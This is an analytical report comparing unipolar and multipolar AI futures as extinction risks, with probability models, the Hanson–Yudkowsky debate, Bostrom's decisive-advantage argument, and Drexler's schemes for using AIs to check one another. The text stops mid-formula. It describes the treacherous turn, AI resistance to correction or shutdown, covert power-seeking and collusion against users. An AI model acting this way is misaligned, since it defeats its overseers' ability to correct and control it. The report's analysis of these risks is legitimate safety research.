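# Whether one dominant AI or many competing AIs pose the greater risk of human extinction

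## What it means to compare one dominant AI with many competing AIs

Some researchers think that AI systems will surpass people at nearly every intellectual task and could then wipe out humanity, but they disagree about how this would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that the danger is a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human or organisation) whose aims are incompatible with human survival. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, sees more of the danger in an economy of many AIs that trade and compete until humans have no role in it, without any one AI seizing power. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, has argued that AIs with different aims may merge into one agent, which would make the two scenarios nearly the same.

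Comparing the two cases is difficult because writers use the same words for different things and because "which is riskier?" can mean several things. A person can consistently answer "one AI" to one version of the question and "many AIs" to another.

### One AI, many AIs and singletons

A unipolar outcome is a future in which one AI, or one group of people acting through AI, holds power that nobody can contest. A multipolar outcome is one in which several AIs, or several powers that use AI, persist with different aims and none dominates. The distinction depends more on aims than on the number of programs, so a million copies of one program that share the same aims count as one AI, while two programs from the same company with different aims count as two.

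Other sources draw the line differently. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, count only superintelligent AIs that pursue power for themselves, so a dictator who ruled the world through an obedient AI has no obvious place in their scheme. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, refers to one or several "AI-enabled superpowers", a term that can include states and companies. The wiki entry *Multipolar Scenarios* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, requires only that no single AI or agent take over the world, so it includes a future in which AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

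The older term "singleton" overlaps with "unipolar" but does not mean the same thing. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also allows that a moral code could become a singleton. If its followers were required to favour one another and could monitor compliance well enough, holdouts would find it in their interest to join, and the code could end up governing the whole world. A government of the entire Earth would not be a singleton if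 independent space colonies were within reach.

The concept of a singleton is broad enough to include a well-enforced treaty among several AI powers, so a world can have a singleton even while those powers remain separate and have different aims.

Bostrom does not consider singletons inherently bad. All of them can solve global coordination problems, including arms races that could end in extinction and evolutionary pressures that push a population toward outcomes nobody would choose. Many independent powers may never manage this. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a single state adopts a ruinous system today, rivals overtake it, neighbours may invade, some of its people leave, and the example of better-run countries encourages reformers. A bad singleton faces none of these checks, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

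One route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world. For instance, an agency with a breakthrough in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. Since the prediction is only about what happens eventually, someone can accept it and still expect a long period of competition first, which humanity might not survive.

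### Misalignment, extinction and existential catastrophe

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from what the people it should serve want. Intent alignment is the narrower property of trying to do what one's own user or owner wants. An intent-aligned AI can still help to end humanity, because its owner may not mind. Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, uses "successionism" to mean accepting machines as humanity's replacement. He guesses that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. These percentages deserve little weight because they come from his conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not from a survey. Whatever the true figures, misalignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for extinction, so a forecast of misalignment is not a forecast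 of extinction.

Extinction here means the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is wider and takes in any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divides existential risks into four classes:

- human extinction before humanity reaches technological maturity (roughly, the most productivity and control over nature that is feasible);
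- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets that far;
- flawed realization, in which it gets there in a dismal way that nobody can repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there with good prospects and then loses them for good.

In the first class, "humanity" means intelligent life that originates on Earth, not the species *Homo sapiens*. If AIs killed every person and then carried on building, that would be extinction in the everyday sense, but not under a literal reading of Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life from Earth would survive. The case would more naturally fall under flawed realization, assuming that what the AIs built was worth little.

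The wider term, "existential catastrophe", has no settled definition either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the candidates and asks, among other things, whether to define it ex post (roughly, by how the future turns out) or ex ante (by what happens to the future's prospects at the time). Suppose AIs took all power from humans but then happened to treat them well forever, so that humans never went extinct. The loss of power might count as an existential catastrophe under an ex ante definition but not under an ex post one.

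A probability of existential catastrophe cannot be used as a probability of extinction. The gap between the two probabilities may also differ between one dominant AI and many competing AIs. If a single AI would kill everyone, while competing AIs would more often leave people alive but powerless, the two outcomes would look more alike if we counted existential catastrophes rather than deaths.

### Three ways to read "which is riskier"

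One reading concerns conditional risk, the chance of extinction if a given outcome occurs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein address a similar question with a thought experiment in which each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about ten percent of them will advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people do better in the second case, where they might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

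They call this judgment tentative, and they name the main thing that could overturn it. Persistent war among AIs could kill humans as bystanders, and if such war were likely enough, relying on a single AI might be safer. The arithmetic is also weak, because a large population comes out about ten percent friendly only if each AI's values are more or less independent of the others'. If developers all use similar training methods, the AIs may turn out friendly or unfriendly together. The choice is then between a ten percent chance of one friendly AI and something like a ten percent chance of many, which removes most of the advantage of having many AIs.

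A different reading asks how much of the total risk each outcome contributes, and for that one also needs to know how likely each outcome is. Write U for a unipolar outcome, M for a multipolar one and E for extinction. If every future under consideration falls under either U or M and none under both, then

P(E) = P(U)P(E|U) + P(M)P(E|M)

Here P(E|U) is the chance of extinction given a unipolar outcome, and the product P(U)P(E|U) is what unipolar outcomes add to the total. An example with invented numbers shows how the two readings come apart:

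| Outcome | Probability of the outcome | Conditional risk of extinction | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Multipolar | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.26 |

The unipolar outcome is two and a half times as deadly, but the multipolar outcome contributes more to the total risk, 0.16 against 0.10. With these conditional risks, the multipolar contribution stays larger until the probability of a unipolar outcome exceeds two sevenths, or about 0.29. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous each outcome is but disagree about which contributes more to the total risk, because they assign different probabilities to the outcomes.

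That probability is itself very hard to pin down. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat it as a separate problem and build a simple model of it, in which the first power-seeking AI tries to disable the next one before it can protect itself. The attack succeeds, and the outcome is unipolar, if

attack time < lag time + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's. The model turns guesses about these durations into a probability. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack that takes 6 and a defence that takes 3, a unipolar outcome is almost certain. Cut the lag to 15 and lengthen the attack to 30, and the probability drops to about 0.003. Both sets of inputs are illustrations, not measurements. They do show that modest-looking disagreements about timing can move P(U) from one end of the scale to the other, and the sum above moves with it.

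On the remaining reading, the question is where extra effort would reduce the risk most. The answers to the other two readings don't settle this. With the same invented numbers, if a research programme could cut either conditional risk by a tenth, it would reduce the total by 0.016 on the multipolar side and by 0.010 on the unipolar side. But if the same work could halve the unipolar risk, it would reduce the total by 0.05, and the unipolar side would be the better target even though it contributes less to the total.

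One can also try to change which outcome occurs. Moving 0.1 of probability from unipolar to multipolar lowers the total risk in the example from 0.26 to 0.23, so a person who thinks most of the risk comes from multipolar futures could still have reason to make them more likely. This assumes that the conditional risks stay the same, which they might not, since a policy that spreads powerful AI more widely could also make the competition fiercer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make recommendations of this kind, all aimed at making multipolarity more likely, and advise readers who think unipolarity is safer to reverse them.

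Critch chose what to work on largely by how few others were working on it. He started on the problem of controlling AI in 2012, and a few years later concluded that multipolar risks would get even less attention than unipolar ones because they are harder to turn into definite research problems. By 2024 he thought loss of control was the more imminent danger but was no longer neglected. He still worked on loss of control about a day a week, but put most of his effort into a healthcare company because he thought industries that serve humans rather than machines could help keep humans in the economy.

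Neglect alone doesn't justify working on a problem, since people may not be able to do much about it. In the LessWrong comments on the 2024 post, a reader asked how such industries would keep their political protection once humans had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that humans must keep some economic or political power to survive at all, and that they still have some in healthcare, as its final customers. He explained more about why he wants the plan to work than about how it would.

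### Sorting the mixed cases

The formula requires each future to fit one category, but many futures are hard to classify. A world can start with many AIs and end with one, as happens in the model above when an attack succeeds, so its category depends on whether we look before or after the attack. Several AIs can also take over together. In one of Critch's 2021 stories, three automated organisations divide the Earth and the space above it into conical sectors to avoid fighting one another. To humans, this might feel much like a takeover by a single power, although three remain. A treaty can create a singleton with many members too.

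The rest of this report classifies outcomes by who holds power when humanity's fate is settled, and notes where a source classifies them differently. If one AI has beaten its rivals by then, the outcome is unipolar, even if many AIs competed earlier. If several AIs together push humans aside, the outcome is multipolar if they keep their separate aims and unipolar if they have already merged into one agent. A treaty leaves the outcome multipolar as long as its members could still break it, and makes it unipolar once an enforcing body holds power that no member can resist. This last boundary is blurry, but any rule would probably have a blurry boundary somewhere.

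Extinction can become unavoidable years before anyone dies. Critch separates the developments that would make it unavoidable from the deaths that follow, but he classifies cases by their first decisive cause, not by who holds power. In the same comments, he explained that if people lose control of an early AI and an expanding machine economy then kills them, he counts that as loss of control, because nobody could have prevented extinction once control was lost. By the rule above, the same case is unipolar only if the escaped AI was the single dominant AI when extinction became unavoidable. His 35% for extinction through early loss of control, alongside a further 50% for the gradual industrial route, is therefore not an estimate of unipolar risk.

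## From 2008: why a single misaligned superintelligence is held to be the main danger

The fear of one dominant AI came first in this dispute, and the idea behind it is older still. Yudkowsky opens his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Yudkowsky added that this process would probably run inside a single project, too fast for anyone else to catch up. In full, the argument runs as follows:

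1. AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own development.
2. One project reaches this point first, and its lead grows because its AI now improves faster than its rivals' AIs do.
3. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The AI's aims are not what people want, because nobody knows how to give it the right ones.
5. Nobody can correct the AI or switch it off, since it resists and is more capable than anyone who tries.
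6. Humans die, either because they are obstacles or because the AI uses the resources that keep them alive.

Only the claims about research speed, the growing lead and the strategic advantage give a reason to expect one dominant AI. The claims about wrong aims, failed correction and human deaths could be true of any sufficiently powerful superintelligence, including one with rivals. So someone can doubt that one project would pull far ahead and still expect superintelligent AIs to kill everyone.

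### The 2008 debate

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky about the early steps in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They debated live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and Hanson wrote about the subject again in 2014, as Dai and Crowley recount in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Yudkowsky and Hanson used "foom" to mean a fast, local increase in an AI's capability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky defining "fast" as weeks or hours, not years or decades. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop. Hanson expected something closer to the farming and industrial revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view as one in which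 many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention helps with the next.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson took his concepts from the economics of growth because researchers had tested them for decades. Yudkowsky objected in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) that grouping self-improving AI with farming and industry already assumed most of Hanson's conclusion.

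To explain why AI would be different, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared AI research with interest on an investment. Suppose human researchers, whose own ability stays the same, add to an AI's capability at a constant rate m. After time t its capability is

y = mt

Now suppose the AI does the research, so its rate of improvement depends on how capable it already is:

dy/dt = my

If an AI starts with a capability of 1, the solution is y = e^(mt), so its capability grows like an investment whose owner keeps reinvesting the returns.

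Yudkowsky did not expect real progress to follow this smooth curve. He compared an improving AI with a pile of uranium, in which a little more material can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k)

which is 10 when k is 0.9. If k stays above 1, improvements continue until the AI runs into physical limits. Yudkowsky thought that progress at a pace people could follow would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

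One reader replied in the comments that m can take any value, and that nothing in the equation separates slow growth from fast. A value of k above 1 also leaves the speed open, since improvements keep coming but each could take an hour or a year. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could decline to make quantitative predictions and still call gradual growth unlikely. He answered that one can judge a target to be small without knowing exactly where an object will land, and that human timescales are a small target. This argument works only if the possible speeds range very widely around the human one, and he gave no measurement of that range. A commenter also pointed out that people do all the early research and build the hardware, so AI progress begins on a human timescale.

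Yudkowsky thought that, besides improving itself, an AI could grow suddenly by acquiring more computing power. He imagined an AI that would need fifty years to carry out the changes it had already identified. If it took over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rented a great many, it might have 10,000 times the computing power. He allowed that this might make its research only ten times faster, but that would still cut fifty years to five, and every later improvement would also run on the added hardware. He expected another jump once an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do.

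To explain why there would be one winner, Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, another post in the exchange, that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned, because each would store its knowledge in a form the others could not use. He also argued that an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could adapt the change for another AI. Its improvements would therefore compound within that AI rather than spread to others.

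Yudkowsky made a related point about supply chains. A country that received a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because it would have no chip factories to make more. A group that controlled its own manufacturing and research would depend on nobody, and a small lead could then grow quickly. If researchers existed as software running 10,000 times faster than a human brain, a group that improved its software fifty minutes before its rivals would get nearly a year of extra research from that lead. Yudkowsky said he did not really believe in this future, but he used it to show why races become less stable as each competitor brings more of its supply chain and research in-house.

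Yudkowsky thought an AI with a decisive lead would face an easy choice. In his example, an "unfriendly" AI (one without human-friendly aims) gets a payoff of 10 for sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. The example is circular, since an AI with modest aims, or with scruples about taking control, would score the options differently. Yudkowsky accepted that such AIs were possible but thought that an AI with alien aims would seize everything, including the atoms in human bodies. Hanson replied that if "unfriendly" simply meant an AI that saw itself in a total war, of course it would fight instead of trading, and that Yudkowsky had not yet defined the word any other way.

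Yudkowsky did not think people would be safe if he was wrong about a single AI winning. He argued that even if AIs shared their improvements freely, nobody could install them in a biological brain, so humans would be like a country in which no one could invest. He also thought several unfriendly AIs might compromise with one another and consume the biosphere together. In the formula for total risk, he thought P(U) was high, but he did not think P(E|M) was low.

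### Hanson's case that innovations spread

Hanson thought that futurists habitually overestimate how independent a group can be. In *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay he reposted during the debate, he observed that progress in each part of the world depends on progress everywhere else. For one small group to take over, advances in its field would have to depend only on other advances in that field, which the group could keep producing by itself. Those advances would also have to be enough to let the group dominate everyone else without much outside help. Hanson doubted that either condition would hold. He also thought that automation need not make groups more self-sufficient, since they could automate different parts of production and trade with one another.

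Yudkowsky answered that a typical computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines, even though sending information cost almost nothing. He admitted that this example proved nothing, and it is now out of date, because people routinely send AI tasks to remote data centres full of specialised chips.

In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson added that any new technology can look like a contest that one side must win, just because each side expects the others to treat it that way. Anyone who thinks AI is different therefore needs a further reason. Yudkowsky tried to supply one by describing three possible landscapes for technological competition. In a smooth landscape, nobody dominates, even if competitors keep their discoveries secret. In a steeper one, a competitor can pull ahead through secrecy, but sharing prevents this. In a landscape with cliffs, a competitor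 can share everything up to some date, make one more discovery and still be able to take over. The expectation of a contest that one side must win can be self-fulfilling only in the second landscape. Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology in that landscape, but he thought AI belonged in the one with cliffs.

Hanson granted that a sudden advantage was possible. He expected computers to one day run detailed copies of human brains, and thought that if one group made the last breakthrough when computers were already very cheap, it could gain enormous wealth. But he argued that most competition happens within systems of peace and property, where winners seldom hurt others much by spending what they have won. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he still thought it quite unlikely that one team would find a design innovation powerful enough to go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

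Later experience gives each of them some support. Yudkowsky's case against expecting projects to share improvements rested on how much AI designs differed in 2008. Since then most leading developers have settled on versions of the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, so at least one major innovation did spread. Yudkowsky did better on generality. He doubted that an AI could match people at something like biology research without also being able to learn many other jobs, and today's leading systems are general-purpose. Neither fact shows whether a project would share its improvements once its AI did most of the research, when secrecy would be worth much more.

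Others have since defended the gradual view with different arguments. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a measurable definition of a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because AIs that are fair at improving themselves should come before one that is excellent at it. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a multipolar outcome is more probable because returns to intelligence grow less than proportionally, hardware is physically hard to scale, and competitors are close together.

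These are all arguments against one AI getting far ahead. They give no reason to think that the AIs sharing the lead would have better aims. If Hanson is right about how innovations spread, P(U) falls, but P(E|M) could still be high or low.

### Bostrom on decisive strategic advantage

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the argument its most systematic form. Bostrom wrote the speed of a takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, as a ratio:

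rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called the point at which the AI itself begins to supply most of the effort the crossover point. Growth then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly. This account is more careful than the claim that progress must either fizzle or explode, because it allows for diminishing returns, but nobody knows how to measure optimisation power or recalcitrance in advance.

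Bostrom then compared the length of the takeoff with the time separating competitors. In past technological races, the runner-up often trailed by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union, for instance, tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, one project will probably finish before another begins, but if it lasts decades, several can go through it at the same time.

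For a takeoff of medium length, the result depends on when growth speeds up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote Bostrom's example of a project that takes a year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with nine months before the crossover point and three months after it. If the project has a modest six-month lead, it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12. Its nearest rival, which started in month 6, is then still three months short of the crossover point and depends mostly on human researchers.

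The holder of a decisive strategic advantage may choose not to take over the world. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to conquer the world. Bostrom thought human governments hold back for reasons that might not apply to an AI with a single open-ended aim: they are unsure of success, their members disagree, they dislike the drawbacks of a takeover, and they often care less about a second large gain than about the first.

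Bostrom's explanation of why nobody could correct a misaligned AI applies whether or not the AI has rivals. A misaligned AI that understood its situation would behave well while it was weak, because its developers would otherwise change it or shut it down. It would act on its real aims only once nobody could stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour in testing is poor evidence of good aims, since friendly and unfriendly AIs would both show it.

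Bostrom made two more claims about any superintelligence. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final aim, so high intelligence does not make an AI kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, AIs with very different final aims would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. Bostrom argued that even a limited aim, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might not prevent this, because the AI could go on using resources indefinitely to become more certain that it had counted correctly.

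Bostrom combined these claims with the strategic advantage to argue that the first superintelligence could shape the whole future, might well have aims unrelated to human welfare, and would have reason to gather resources without limit. He concluded that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome and that humanity could easily go extinct. An AI might kill people deliberately in an opening strike or, if it had nothing to fear from them, destroy their habitat while building things for its own purposes. In this version of the argument, having only one AI adds to the danger because nothing else is powerful enough to stop it from taking what humans need.

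### How long a lead has to be

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's attack-and-defence model formalises Bostrom's question about leads. Besides lag time (LT), attack time (AT) and defence time (DT), it includes a takeoff time (TT), which runs from an AI's creation until it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence. Lag time is the gap between the starts of the two AIs' takeoffs, and attack and defence times start when takeoff ends. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers another AI unless that AI has already completed a defence.

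If the leader starts at time zero, its attack lands at TT + AT. The rival starts later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the model's basic inequality:

AT < LT + DT

Suppose that takeoff takes 100 days, an attack 12 and a defence 10. Whether the leader wins then depends on the lag:

| | Lag of 5 days | Lag of 1 day |
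|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes takeoff | Day 100 | Day 100 |
| Rival finishes takeoff | Day 105 | Day 101 |
| Leader's attack lands | Day 112 | Day 112 |
| Rival's defence is ready | Day 115 | Day 111 |
| Result | Leader wins | Rival holds out |

If an attack takes 12 days and a defence takes 10, a rival that starts five days after the leader won't be ready until day 15, so the leader wins even though defending is quicker than attacking. A rival that starts only one day later is ready on day 11 and survives. A slower takeoff would not change either outcome as long as both AIs took equally long over it.

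The lag works in the other direction if the rival is the one that attacks. Against a leader that has chosen to defend itself, the rival succeeds only if

LT + AT < DT

With a one-day lag and the same attack and defence times, the rival's attack fails because success would require 13 to be less than 10.

A single winner is certain if either the defence or the lag lasts longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days. That person might put 92% on at least one of these conditions being true. The probability of a unipolar outcome would then be at least 92%, because the leader can also win when neither condition is true, as in the five-day case above.

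The model also works with uncertain durations. If LT, DT and AT are independent and normally distributed, the chance of a unipolar outcome is the chance that LT + DT − AT is above zero. In the earlier example, the average of LT + DT − AT was −12 and the chance was about 0.003. If the average AT falls from 30 to 20 and the spreads stay the same, the chance rises to about 0.32.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity to discuss attack and defence times. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in a large system, they will probably find different flaws, and the attacker gets in. Small investments therefore tend to favour attack. With enough investment, the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may pass to defence. Superintelligent AIs might invest a great deal, so we may learn little about them from small contests.

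The simple model assumes that the leader always attacks and the rival always defends. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the AIs choose, the leader still usually attacks, unless it would lose a lot by failing, such as trade. Uncertainty about which AI is ahead makes attack less attractive, because an AI that wrongly thinks it leads may leave itself undefended. Extra rivals also make attack less attractive, because the leader has to beat all of them to end up alone. If it had an independent 80% chance against each of five rivals, its chance of beating them all would be about 33%.

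The model conflicts with Bostrom's account because it assumes that a completed defence always works, however much stronger the attacker has become. In Bostrom's example, the leader stays six months ahead, but its lead in capability widens as growth speeds up. That wider lead makes no difference in the model. If a strong enough attacker could break through any defence, the shape of the takeoff would matter, and the model would understate the leader's chances.

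The model also assumes that the AIs can't settle their differences by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that the leader could take any concessions offered and then attack anyway. If AIs could make promises they couldn't break, the leader would have less reason to fight.

Even when the leader clearly wins in the model, the loser is another AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AIs and humans would look more like a conventional war, which their model does not describe. Concluding that humans would go extinct requires further premises about the winner's goals and how it would use its power.

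### Yudkowsky and Soares on any superintelligence

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares concentrate on those premises in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die. Sudden takeoff plays a much smaller part in the book than it did in the 2008 argument. Their claim would still apply if AI progress were gradual, or if several companies built superintelligences in the same year.

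Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing its aims into it directly. They do not fully understand what the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares think the result will be an AI with strange preferences that happened to produce good behaviour in training. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy, although people later invented sweeteners that supply none.

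A superintelligence with such preferences would have little use for people. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the reasons it might keep them, such as their labour, their value as trading partners or their charm as pets, and find none convincing. It would also have some reason to remove humans, because they could build a rival superintelligence. The book illustrates how extinction could happen with a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, secretly builds up its power and uses an engineered disease against humanity. The argument doesn't depend on there being only one such AI, as there is in the story.

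The comparison with evolution is open to challenge because AI developers can inspect what they build, run tests and try again, which evolution could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can practise only on AIs too weak to take over, and that the methods have to work the first time on an AI strong enough to succeed. How much this matters depends on how different the two kinds of AI are. Lessons from one generation are more likely to carry over to the next if capability grows in small steps than if it jumps. The speed of progress therefore affects how likely the last steps of the argument are, even though the book's case does not depend on a sudden takeoff.

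Whether takeover implies extinction is a separate dispute. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an AI would use the matter and energy on which people depend, and that it was unlikely to care about people in the particular way that would make it spare them. Christiano replied in the comments that sparing them might take only a minute share of an AI's resources, so even slight concern for humans might be enough, though he still took the possibility of mass deaths seriously. If Christiano is right, P(E|U) falls, but the chance of existential catastrophe hardly changes, because the survivors would still have lost control of their future. This could change whether one AI or many poses the greater extinction risk. A single AI without rivals can easily spare a few resources for humans, whereas an AI in fierce competition might fall behind if it gave up any. But with many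 AIs, there is a better chance that at least one cares about people and has the power to protect them. If Soares is right, even slight kindness is too unlikely to make much difference, and P(E|U) stays close to the probability that the dominant AI is misaligned.

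## From 2008: whether many AIs would check one another or merge into one

If several AIs remain powerful, humans might survive even if none of the AIs is kind, because the AIs could keep one another in check and humans could live under whatever rules kept the peace among them. Hanson argued for something like this in 2009. But in 2008 Dai had suggested that AIs with different aims might find it more efficient to merge into a single agent, which would leave no rivals to check it.

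### Living under the AIs' own law

Hanson wrote *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) after a workshop where most of two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had missed the larger point. People who must leave their country look for one where they can earn a living without fearing for their lives or property, rather than consulting surveys of its inhabitants' values. Hanson thought people should judge robots the same way, at least while robots are not vastly more capable than humans.

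Once robots are vastly more capable than humans, humans will be more like retirees who move abroad with savings and no skills to sell. They will need the robots to respect their property. Hanson thought the robots might do so if they used the same law among themselves as they used with humans. Each robot would uphold property rights because it relied on them too, and in a very rich universe even modest savings would buy a comfortable life. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he added that older generations could pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thought enforcing such contracts would be easier and safer than proving that an AI and all its successors would have benign values.

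Hanson did not explain why AIs couldn't keep property law for themselves and leave humans out of it. The researcher Katja Grace tried to explain this in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority first, and each person they approach might report them. A successful robbery also sets a precedent that endangers the robbers. Suppose sixty of a hundred equally powerful AIs rob the other forty. Thirty-one of the sixty could then rob the remaining twenty-nine, so an AI that joins the first robbery has reason to fear a second. Neither obstacle depends on human feelings such as compassion.

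Grace also thought the protection would fail if three AIs had as much power as everyone else combined, because a plot would then need far fewer members. It would also fail if there were a sharp line between humans and AIs, because AIs could agree to rob only "the humans" without fearing that they would be next. She therefore thought people would be safer among a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, and that separate legal systems for humans and AIs would be a terrible idea.

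A commenter on a 2019 post by Dai drew a discouraging comparison with European empires, which fought one another constantly and still divided much of the world between them. A Native American nation that relied on the laws Europeans used among themselves would have made a disastrous mistake, because the Europeans had the kind of dividing line that worried Grace.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to change the law before AIs become that powerful. They use game-theoretic models to argue that, under today's law, humans and AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though conflict harms both. They fear that one side will permanently disempower or destroy the other, which is a broader category than human extinction. They propose giving AIs some of the rights that companies have, so that AIs can make contracts, own property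 and sue over harm. An AI with these rights could profit from peaceful trade and would have something to lose in a conflict. But the incentive to trade is strongest while humans still have something to sell, so it protects Hanson's retirees less.

### Using AIs to check other AIs

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made a different case for having many AIs. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, was concerned with systems that answer questions for people who control what each system can see and which other systems it can contact. Some systems propose answers, and others look for errors and deception. The usual objection is that superintelligent systems would collude against their users. Drexler replied that users can arrange things so that collusion is likely to fail:

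- many systems take part, and a single defector is enough to expose the plot;
- the systems differ in training, knowledge and purpose, and some have the job of finding fault with others;
- information passes between them only through a few channels;
- each system answers one question at a time and remembers nothing of earlier rounds;
- the systems lack shared knowledge of their situation.

A hypothetical example shows why diversity matters. Suppose ten critics examine a plan with a hidden trap, and each has an independent 30% chance of exposing it. The chance that all ten miss it or stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the critics are copies of one system and all behave alike, that chance rises to 70%.

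Drexler restated the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) and set out how an organisation might use such systems. AI models compete to write and criticise plans, people choose between the plans with AI advice, specialised agents carry out the steps, and other systems monitor the work. The arrangement includes no single superintelligent agent with its own long-term project.

Drexler claims that some arrangements can prevent collusion, so one that fails does not refute him. In an exchange with him, Yudkowsky granted that weak AIs might fail to cooperate with one another, but asked how anyone could use them to stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that people could use them to design defences and build those defences first, while the defenders still controlled far more resources than any future attacker. Yudkowsky's question is fair because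 Drexler's safeguards protect only the people who use them, and a less careful developer could still release an unsupervised AI.

Some people also hope that if two AIs were fighting, humans could be useful allies to one of them and tip the balance, even if they couldn't defeat either AI on their own. Having several AIs of unrelated design raises the chance that at least one is well aligned. Both arguments assume that the AIs stay separate.

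### Why AIs might merge

*trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a message to the SL4 mailing list, began with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and each will miss some opportunities because it doesn't know what the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, which arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. Agency costs never go away, because the company always has to watch its staff.

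Two AIs could avoid agency costs by building a third AI with aims they agree on and giving it everything they own. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI was running. He concluded that a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

He was less sure about minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. Such minds could all adopt the same aims if a trusted third party checked that they had. The process might stop when only two large groups remained, since no third party would be left to check them.

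To describe the shared aims, Dai used utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. If A and B have utility functions U_A and U_B, the new AI maximises

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

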